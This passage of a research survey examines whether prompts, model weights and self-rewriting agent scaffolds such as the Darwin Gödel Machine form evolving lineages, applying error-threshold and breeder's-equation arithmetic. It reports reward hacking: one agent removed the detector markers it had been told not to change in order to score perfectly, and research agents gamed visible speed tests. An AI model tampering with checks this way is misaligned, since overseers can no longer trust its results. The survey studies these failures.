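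In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 generations, all ten expressed roughly the same moderate confidence. The gap between the five more tentative texts and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25 on a ten-point scale.

Chains don't always settle on one text. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing often ends in a two-step cycle, in which the model alternates between two wordings. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some chains fall into cycles while others keep producing new sentences. Separate chains can also settle on different results. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models alternately described and redrew images, and 700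 separate chains ended in 12 kinds of picture.

Notes that agents keep for themselves are closer to prompts than news articles are, and they have similar problems. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model rewriting all its notes suddenly reduces them to a short summary and then performs much worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested whether long inputs could explain such losses. Adding irrelevant problems to GPT-5.5's input, which lengthened it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The repeated rewriting seems to cause most of the loss.

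Copying an instruction file preserves it better than having a model recreate it. Shanto and colleagues compared 278 sections of model-written files with the developers' own versions. The model fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4% of the sections, partly preserved it in 61.2%, and left out the other 19.4%.

### Why convergence works against selection

Once a text has converged on an attractor, further rewrites change it little and tend to undo any accidental change. Someone who compared each version with the one before it would find high copying fidelity.

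But convergence also erases the differences that selection acts on. If a good prompt and a bad one both turn into the same average prompt, choosing the good one makes no difference to later generations. In the breeder's equation, b falls towards 0, so the response to selection does too.

Selecting in every generation helps, but only up to a point. Suppose rewriting pulls prompts towards a score of 50 and keeps a fraction b of each prompt's distance from 50. If the chosen parents always score S points above their generation's average, the average levels off at

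50 + bS/(1 − b)

With S = 2, it levels off at 68 if each rewrite keeps 90% of the distance and at 52 if each keeps half. Improvements can therefore accumulate for longer when rewrites are more faithful.

The transmission chains may exaggerate the problem for prompts. Perez and colleagues' measures wouldn't distinguish between two prompts that have the same length and tone but give opposite instructions. The experiments also didn't include any selection among copies.

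### Evolving prompts automatically

Prompt optimisers combine rewriting with selection. *Promptbreeder* (2023) keeps a population of prompts, compares two at a time by their scores on sample questions, and replaces the worse one with an altered copy of the better one. A language model makes the alteration by following instructions in a second text, the mutation prompt. Promptbreeder also alters the mutation prompts, so it can find better ways of producing variants.

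In one of Promptbreeder's methods, the model receives a successful solution and writes an instruction that could have led to it. Promptbreeder calls this Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The scoring method stays fixed, so Promptbreeder can't produce a new standard of success.

*GEPA* (2025) makes more use of what went wrong:

1. Run a prompt on a few tasks and record the model's reasoning and errors.
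2. Ask a language model to diagnose the errors and write a better prompt.
3. Keep the new prompt if it scores higher on those tasks.
4. Choose the next parent from the prompts that do best on at least one example.

The last step preserves variety among the prompts. Suppose one prompt solves eight problems out of ten, and another solves five, including one that no other prompt solves. Choosing by average score would discard the second prompt, but GEPA can still build on it. Competition preserved unusual models in the merging experiments in much the same way.

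Across six tasks, GEPA beat the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. GRPO used 24,000 runs, so one thirty-fifth would be fewer than 700. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%. It works on program code too, which makes it similar to agents that rewrite their own code.

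GEPA keeps its earlier prompts word for word, so a bad rewrite doesn't destroy the good prompt it came from. Eigen's model has no stored originals like these. GEPA also adds each improvement it finds to its store, unlike a fixed archive. Optimisers can still lose variety, though. *Agentic Context Engineering* cites work on writing software tests in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same short, generic instruction.

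### The same prompt in a different model

A prompt can be copied perfectly and still lose its effect when a different model reads it. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested this with four models. It turned each model's reasoning into a prompt of advice, then gave the prompt to that model and to the other three. The average changes in score, in percentage points, were:

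| Task | Model's own prompt | Another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting program errors | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Solving programming problems | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Predicting a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Across all the tests, a model gained 3.5 points from its own prompt and 1.3 from another model's, so nearly two thirds of the benefit disappeared even though the text did not change.

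Other results vary widely. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 prompt transfers between models improved the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one of 11 models lowered the others' accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of logical inference. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) evolved prompts on a small Qwen model to make its writing more varied, and they also worked on two larger Qwen models. But prompts evolved on Llama and Mistral models increased the small Qwen model's variety only about two thirds as much as its own prompts did.

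Plain facts and rules seem to transfer better than finely tuned wording. Wang and colleagues took rules that developers had added to real skills, such as running a particular command, and tested them on 21 models. Adding the rule made every model more likely to comply, by an average of 41 percentage points among the 16 models with public weights. The gain came mainly from rules naming a command or file that the old skill hadn't mentioned and no model could have guessed.

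A rule's effect also depends on the agent scaffold. Many scaffolds show the model only a skill's name and description at first, and load the full text when the model opens the skill. In this setup, four agents kept only about half of the gain from an added rule, because they didn't always open the skill.

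## Do agent scaffolds that rewrite themselves build lineages?

An agent scaffold is mostly program code, so an agent that can write software can also edit the scaffold it runs on. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that do this repeatedly, testing each new version and recording its parent. The resulting records of ancestry are far better than those for public models. They show later agents inheriting earlier improvements and building on them, though so far only in short runs with noisy tests.

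### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats this cycle:

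1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Have a separate model read the record of a task that the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, the child, on programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive with its score and ancestry.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The chance that an agent becomes the next parent is proportional to

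weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.05 with nine. An agent that scores only 20% but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen as the better agent with nine.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles, each producing one new agent. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On all of Polyglot, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. This gain was 16.5 points instead of 24, probably because the highest-scoring agent among many tends to have had some luck with the questions.

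They also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. The second row suggests that improved agents are also better at making improvements, since the only difference is which agent does the editing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap there is probably not just luck. The SWE-bench results are harder to check because one run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

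### One improvement and its descendants

The first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it. One of its descendants added a way to view a chosen range of lines. Agent 24 built on that version and swapped the overwriting tool for one that replaces a given piece of text with another. The new tool makes no change if the text appears more than once, which prevents some edits in the wrong place.

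Many later agents descend from agent 24, and the best agent's history contains the same patch to the editing tool. That history also includes a check that rejects a proposed fix if it changes only test files, then lets the agent try again. Other changes had the agent attempt a task several times and use another model to pick the best attempt. These improvements arose separately and accumulated in one line. Selection can build something complex only if heredity allows this kind of accumulation.

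The best agent's direct ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them and lost all their descendants, including the best agent. Some of these drops may be measurement error, since an agent that really solves 40% of tasks will often score 6 percentage points too high or too low on a set of 60. Keeping lower-scoring agents helps whether the drop is real or not.

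### Judging an agent by its descendants

A good coding agent isn't necessarily a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore chose parents by the results of their whole families. A family, or clade, is an agent together with all of its descendants, and its score is

family score = tasks passed by the family / tasks attempted by the family

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own, 60% to 40%, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B because B and its descendants together pass 56% of their tasks, compared with 28% for A and its descendants. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk production.

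The choice is partly random, so that families with few results still have a chance of being picked. The system also tests agents on one task at a time and can stop early if an agent does poorly, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent through a fixed set of tests.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how well different scores predicted the best average result among an agent's descendants. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the agent's own score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine uses, and 0.78 for the family score, after they excluded the family results most closely tied to the outcome being predicted. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the gap narrows to 0.41 versus 0.51, although on Polyglot the family score still predicts much better.

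One comparison tested three systems that started from the same agent and were limited to 800 single-task tests. One of the three, SICA, is an earlier self-editing agent. It had improved from 17% to 53% on a random part of SWE-bench, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
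| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, which is weak evidence of a better agent. The saving in computing time is clearer, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

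A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the system had never used, compared with 34.8% for the first agent, so at least part of the improvement generalized.

### Learning from other branches

In both systems, an agent edits itself after looking at one of its own failures. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two other sources of evidence. An agent can compare its records on two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its record on one task with that of an agent from another branch, ideally one that succeeded.

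The second method is a form of horizontal transmission that works by imitation. The agent reads what the other agent did and writes its own version of whatever seemed to help instead of copying the code, so the new code should fit the rest of its scaffold.

Using a small Qwen model and 200 tests, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score was 74.6% without learning from other branches and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither method, scored between these two figures, so differences of a few points are probably chance. The full system's 15-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. Each run produced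 only 24 new agents, too few to show whether the gains would continue over many generations.

### AIDE²: a lineage of research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites agents that do AI research, such as training models and improving algorithms. AIDE² edits the best agent so far and accepts the new version only if it gets a higher grade on data the agent never sees. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

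The final agent matched or beat the company's agent on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. But its ancestor from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four.

Some of the inherited changes are easy to understand. The first agent always refined its best solution, but the final one divides its effort among five strategies. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Another change penalises solutions whose scores look lucky. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the benchmark runs and found that this penalty had never altered the agent's choice. The change appears to be neutral, and they say that the code may contain other unused leftovers.

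It is debatable how far AIDE² improves itself. In the eight-day run, the company's agent did all the rewriting, so the new agents inherited improvements without helping to make the next ones. Srikanth and colleagues then let the agent from step 47 do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the company's agent did the same job. They call the result inconclusive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is better evidence that an inherited improvement can speed up later ones.

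### What do the agents inherit?

A child starts with a copy of its parent's code, including the prompts, tools and rules for when to retry. It doesn't inherit any change in the underlying model, because the model's weights stay fixed throughout a run. Wang and colleagues liken the weights to hardware.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps the rules for choosing parents outside the agents' code, so agents can't change them. Other systems make more of the process heritable. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure by which they propose improvements. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer evolves together with the coding agents whose work it judges. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. Such changes are like skills learned during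 life, and later agents receive them only if someone or something saves them.

With fixed weights, any real improvement during a run must come from the scaffold. It might still depend on the quirks of one model or one set of tasks. Researchers check this by moving the finished scaffold elsewhere and comparing it with the first scaffold in the same setting:

| System and tasks it evolved on | Moved to | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
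|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Huxley, SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
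| Huxley, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro tasks | 16.7% | 26.7% |

(The last four rows come from Liu and colleagues' tests.)

Scaffolds that evolved on SWE-bench carried over well to other models, sometimes with a larger gain than on the original model. Those that evolved on Polyglot were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues treat the Polyglot scaffold's result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the gain was only 1.2 points, or about three tasks out of 225. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold did worse than the initial scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Heritable improvements clearly exist, but their value depends on the model and the task.

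Agents don't inherit the underlying model, and a newer one can evidently help more than a whole run of self-editing. Liu and colleagues' first scaffold solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks with a 2026 model, before any evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0% with a 2024 model, though the scaffolds and task sets differ somewhat.

### Archives and version control

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive stores the patches that lead from the first agent to each of its descendants. It works like the version control that programmers usually use for code, which records every saved version and the version it came from. Any ancestor can therefore be restored exactly, even if its descendants perform badly, as with the prompts stored by the optimiser GEPA.

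Self-editing often goes wrong. Only 51.3% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. If every edit carried that risk and nobody checked the results, a chain of ten edits would preserve the ability about 0.1% of the time. If the system tests each edit and can return to a stored parent, a fatal error wastes only one attempt.

An archive doesn't help with errors that the tests miss, because a stored ancestor is useful only once someone knows to go back to it. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in later descendants. Noise in the grades causes a similar problem for AIDE², which always builds on the agent with the highest recorded grade. If 100 equally good agents received grades that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade would typically be about 0.025 above the average. AIDE² would accept that agent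 as an improvement and might then reject slightly better agents that were less lucky. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this problem because it builds on many different parents.

### When the score rises but the ability doesn't

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to the record of each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

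Agent 114 achieved a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. Agent 96 had partly solved the real problem but scored 1.67, so selection by score alone would have favoured agent 114. Hiding the detector's code from the agents made such cheating less common but evidently didn't stop it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that searching harder with the wrong measure only produces the wrong behaviour sooner.

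A related risk in the main experiments was that the model suggesting improvements could see SWE-bench's private tests, so it could in principle have passed on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and code changes, and the gains on Polyglot are also evidence against it.

AIDE² produced a more ambiguous case. One task's scoring script failed every test case if a single one crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch made the score more accurate, but it could have raised the agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

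Srikanth and colleagues tested directly for cheating with 38 cases in which agents had to speed up calculations on graphics chips. They counted a case as cheating when the gain on the visible speed test did not carry over to training a real model. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases, the final one in 32% and the company's agent in 39%. Grading on hidden data may have helped, since a trick that works only on the visible test doesn't raise the hidden score, but the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites caused the drop.

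## Does copying among AI systems clear the error threshold?

Under Eigen's formula, copied files clear the error threshold by a wide margin. Text often falls short when a model rewrites it, and distillation keeps so little of a parent model's advantage that selection can barely build on it.

### Weights

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits. Suppose every bit matters and the intact model gains derivatives twice as fast as any damaged version. The limit is then

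u < ln 2 / (1.28 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^−12

or one error in about 185 billion bits. That is roughly 20 times stricter than the rate of 10^−10 per base pair that Boudry and Friederich quote as a typical ceiling on copying errors in plant and animal cells. They don't give an equivalent figure for computers, because it depends on the equipment, electrical noise and even cosmic rays.

If a connection corrupted one bit in a trillion, about 12% of downloads of this model would contain an error. Even that rate hardly matters with checksums, because a corrupted file can be detected and downloaded again.

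Most bits don't matter much. In the earlier bit-flip trials, roughly 200,000 simultaneous random flips made a small 8-bit model collapse only about 5% of the time. If flips act independently, only about one in 4 million causes a collapse, which is equivalent to the model having about 180 critical bits out of 670 million. With a twofold advantage, the model's error threshold rises from one error per billion bits to about four per thousand. This estimate overstates the tolerance because it ignores milder damage and assumes that flips don't become more harmful in larger numbers.

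### Prompts

A prompt is far shorter than a file of weights but can be harder to preserve. Suppose a prompt has 50 instructions, and a model that rewrites it loses each one with probability 2%. All 50 survive in 0.98^50 ≈ 36% of copies, so the full version lasts only if people copy it at least 2.7 times as often as the damaged versions. If they copy it only twice as often, selection can maintain at most 34 instructions. Copying the prompt word for word prevents these losses at any length.

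The 2% is an assumption, but there is a measurement to compare it with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit documents of 52 kinds and then reverse each edit. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merge them again. A perfect editor would restore the original every time. Five of the models preserved this much of the content:

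| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, equivalent to a steady 1.4% per edit. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%, or 3.4% per edit. So a 2% loss is a reasonable guess for a demanding rewrite, though a model that only has to rephrase a list of rules might do better.

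The losses weren't steady, however. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so fidelity over one or two copies poorly predicts fidelity over a long lineage. Laban and colleagues also describe the errors as sparse but severe. If errors cluster, more copies stay intact than the formula predicts for the same average loss, as with the ribozyme QT45.

The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly through all 20 edits. Agent scaffolds may therefore survive rewriting better than prompts do. Giving four models tools to edit files and run code increased their average loss by about 6 points.

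### Traits with no fixed length

Eigen's formula needs a number of sites, but skill at mathematics or a tendency to flatter doesn't consist of a fixed number of parts. The breeder's equation suits such traits better. As with rewritten prompts, if the chosen parents always lead by S points and copies keep a fraction b of that lead, the average can rise by at most

S × b / (1 − b)

That is 9 times S if b is 0.9, but only S if b is 0.5.

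Distillation seems to fall at the low end of copying fidelity. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to train a child of the same design from random starting weights. The child was trained to match its parent's full output probabilities on about 2 billion tokens of the parent's own text, and it recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. But it reproduced a computer program from its training almost perfectly, so fidelity depends on the trait as well as the channel.

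The letter-counting student described earlier kept 48% of its teacher's advantage. With b between a third and 0.48, selection could raise the average by only 0.5 to 0.9 times S, however many generations followed. More training text might raise b, but Hintze couldn't tell whether the child would level off below its parent. Companies usually distil into a student that is already capable, so imperfect copying loses less.

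### The channels compared

The verdicts in this table apply to repeated copying. "Measured" marks results from experiments, "calculated" marks figures derived from how the copying works, and "illustrative" marks assumptions.

| Channel | Unit copied | Fidelity per copy | Tolerance of change | Originals stored? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Bit | Almost 100% with a checksum (calculated) | High for most bits (measured) | Usually | Clears the threshold |
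| Quantised weights | Correct answer | 95% in one 4-bit model (measured) | High above 2 bits (measured) | Usually | Clears it, since repeated rounding adds no error |
| Fine-tuned weights | Skill or habit | From almost nothing to over 99% (measured) | High for random changes, low for coordinated ones (measured) | Usually | Depends on the trait |
| Merged weights | Skill | 54% and 98% of two parents' scores (measured) | Unknown | Usually | Uncertain |
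| Distillation | Skill | 33–48% of the advantage (measured) | Unknown | By the teacher's owner | Too lossy for gains to build up |
| Self-training | Correct answer | 90% (illustrative) | Can lose up to two thirds if the filter favours correct answers 3 to 1 (illustrative) | If the developer keeps old data | Clears it with a good filter |
| Traces of deployment | Habit or phrase | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
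| Prompts copied exactly | Whole text | 100% (calculated) | Not needed | Often | Clears it at any length |
| Prompts rewritten by a model | Instruction | 98% (illustrative) | Low for specific rules (illustrative) | If someone saves them | Fails above 34 instructions with a twofold advantage |
| Self-editing scaffolds | Ability to edit code | 51% (measured) | Unknown | Yes | Clears it only with tests or an archive, unless the advantage is about twofold |

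Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a reproducible way to decide when an AI system has become evolvable enough to require controls. The error threshold alone is not enough to decide this, because any file that a computer copies exactly clears it, even if the file never changes.

### Stored originals and deliberate edits

An archive can keep a lineage intact even when copying is poor. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained chains of simple word-prediction models on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When each model trained only on the previous model's output, 20% of the rare words in the first generation's text remained after 12 generations. Adding 10% human text in each generation raised this to 49%, and keeping all earlier training text preserved every rare word. The results closely matched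 what random loss of words would produce.

But a pretrained language model kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations of training on its own output, well above the predicted 33%. Each generation started again from the same pretrained weights, and Le suggests that these kept restoring words that the text had lost.

Deliberate edits also count as errors in Eigen's formula only if they do harm and get past testing. Suppose a developer changes 10% of a prompt's instructions in each version, a fifth of the changes do harm, and tests catch half of the harmful ones. The error rate is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%. With a twofold advantage, selection can maintain about 70 instructions at that rate, compared with about 7 at 10%. Some of the other changes will presumably be improvements, which the formula leaves out.

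If a trait doesn't affect how often people copy a model, σ is 1 and ln σ is 0, so any error rate above zero is too high to preserve the trait indefinitely. A safeguard that no test measures could disappear this way, unless developers keep returning to a version that still has it.

### What do digital organisms do near the threshold?

Experiments with evolving programs can test the theory because researchers can set the error rate and watch thousands of generations. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) evolved populations of 300 Turing machines, very simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In each generation, the machines gained spare instructions, mutated at random, and competed in pairs to reproduce a target pattern. The winner made two copies of itself and the loser made none.

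The winner's two copies mean that σ is effectively 2. Each instruction has three entries that can mutate, so the most active instructions that selection can maintain is

N = −ln 2 / (3 × ln(1 − p))

where p is the probability that an entry mutates. At p = 0.036% the limit is about 635 instructions, and at p = 0.44% it is 52.

At high mutation rates, the machines added active instructions until they neared the limit, and then their scores almost stopped rising. Better machines still appeared but soon died out. The machines also used instructions wastefully. Those that scored 47 used anywhere from 131 to 443 instructions, although 300 well-chosen ones would be enough for a perfect score of 125. The best score in 3,740 runs was 70. Average performance was highest at the intermediate rate of 0.036%, because lower rates supplied too little variation.

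A prompt that models keep rewriting could approach its limit in the same way, since each new rule that matters is one more that a rewrite can lose. Instruction files for coding agents tend to grow. But Musso and Feverati assume that perfect copying is impossible, so their result doesn't apply to a file that people copy exactly and then extend.

The limit is hard to predict for any particular program. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time, to measure the mutation rate at which slower but more robust programs began to beat faster ones. That rate averaged about 2 mutations per program, compared with 1.4 in an earlier study that had kept the programs' random starting priorities fixed. For one pair of programs, randomising those priorities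 cut the critical rate from 3 to 0.5.

Comas and colleagues found no correlation between the critical rate and program length. This is broadly consistent with Eigen's formula, because their rates are for whole programs and the formula limits errors per whole sequence, u × L, to ln σ, whatever the length.

Hintze has run the closest equivalent with language models. Each tiny model recites a text that contains the code for training its successor, and the successor trains on that text, so any mistake in the recital is a mutation. The ancestor, which Hintze deliberately made a poor copier, produced 24 offspring, but only 5.5% of its copies, about 1.3 per parent, were exact. In the first few generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

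Then two mutations spread, one that enlarged the network and one that raised its learning rate. By generation 16, 92% of copies were exact. Selection can therefore improve copying fidelity if the population survives long enough.

In a separate lineage, Hintze included 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Unselected traits decay, but slowly when copying is accurate.

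### Can copying be too accurate?

Perfect copying preserves improvements but produces no new ones. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which spread at different rates but never vary, so they are at best a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

Selection can favour mutation rates that are too low for long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, ran Avida populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation reached the highest final fitness. When the rate could evolve, both the rate and final fitness ended up far lower. In direct competition, programs that never mutated eliminated those with the best long-term rate within 40 generations in all 50 runs.

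Selection can fail to reach the best mutation rate because harmful mutations hurt a lineage immediately, while useful ones may take hundreds of generations to appear. Clune and colleagues found that selection came close to the best rate when lineages could easily find improvements without first passing through worse versions.

In another of Hintze's experiments, each model passed on its weights by writing a program that copied and mutated them. At the highest mutation rate, about one weight in 10,000 changed per copy. Most of the 100 populations at this rate died out because mutations broke the copying program. Twelve survived because their programs had acquired a character that made Python skip the rest of the mutating line, which turned mutation off. At every rate tested, the surviving models improved only slightly at a simple game of catching falling blocks, from 50% correct to an average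 of 57–60%.

A different lineage learned to play the same game perfectly in 107 steps. It mostly varied the 64 letters that controlled play and copied the rest of its text accurately. Developers can do the same by copying a model's weights exactly while varying its prompt, or by freezing the weights while training an adapter. In Eigen's model, a single error rate determines both how much inherited information a population loses and how much it can explore. Developers can control the two separately, so evolution can continue with exact copying as long as someone or something keeps making changes.

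### Noisy tests and small populations

Even with perfect copying, improvements won't accumulate if nobody can recognise them. Suppose two agents would solve 40% and 42% of all possible tasks, and a developer tests each on a different random set of 60. The better agent scores higher only about 59% of the time, rising to about 74% with 500 tasks each.

This noise also makes the error threshold stricter. Musso and Feverati give a general version of their result, in which the better of two competitors takes the other's place with probability f. The highest tolerable chance of a harmful mutation per copy is then

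f / (1 + f)

If a noisy test compares two agents and picks the better one with probability p, and the winner takes both places, the better agent leaves 2p copies on average. Its excess over one copy, f, is therefore 2p − 1. With a perfect test, selection can withstand harm to 50% of copies. That limit falls to 32% with a 500-task test and to 15% with a 60-task test.

Rare faults are even harder to detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits what tests can reveal about rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and the model's descendants may then inherit it exactly.

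Chance matters more in small populations. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, 47 of 100 Avida populations of ten programs went extinct because their genomes grew large and accumulated harmful mutations. Only one of 100 populations of twenty went extinct, and no populations of thirty or more did. The effect of population size on the critical mutation rate is less clear. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports a strong relationship, but Comas and colleagues found no consistent one.

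A few heavily copied public models have most of the descendants, so which models become popular could depend more on chance than on small differences in quality. The computing time needed for copying also keeps some populations small. Hintze estimates that distilling 100 fairly faithful copies of the 0.6-billion-weight model would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

Small populations of AI models are less fragile than those in Avida, since developers can restore an extinct model from its file.

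### What survives when developers start again?

A base model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing from the weights of earlier models. Suppose a series of fine-tunes has gained 10 points over its base model, and a new base model then scores 15 points higher than the old one. Most developers will switch, and they will lose the 10-point gain unless they can repeat the training on the new model. Prompts and scaffolds are easier to move to the new model, though they often lose some of their benefit.

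Starting again also clears out information that is no longer true. Le distinguishes copies that lose knowledge from copies that faithfully preserve outdated knowledge, and puts both in one formula. In the long run, the share of facts that a lineage gets right is

q = f / (1 − (1 − f) × c × (1 − d))

Here f is the probability that fresh data supplies a fact, c is the probability that copying preserves it, and d is the probability that the fact changes in each generation. If fresh data supplies 10% of the facts, copying is perfect and 10% of facts change each generation, q is about 53%. q is the same if no facts change but copying loses 10% of them. The first lineage gives outdated answers, while the second has lost the facts. In Le's experiments, models that inherited their weights kept more facts in a stable world but gave more outdated answers in a changing one.

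The training recipe may outlast any model's weights. A recipe includes the training code, data, reward signals and tests used to decide which version to release. Composer 2.5, for example, reportedly inherited its recipe from Composer 2 but its weights from Kimi.

Hintze's reciting models are an extreme case because they pass on only a recipe. Each new model starts from random weights and learns from the text its parent produced. The recipe is like a genome, and the weights are more like a body that grows from it and isn't inherited.

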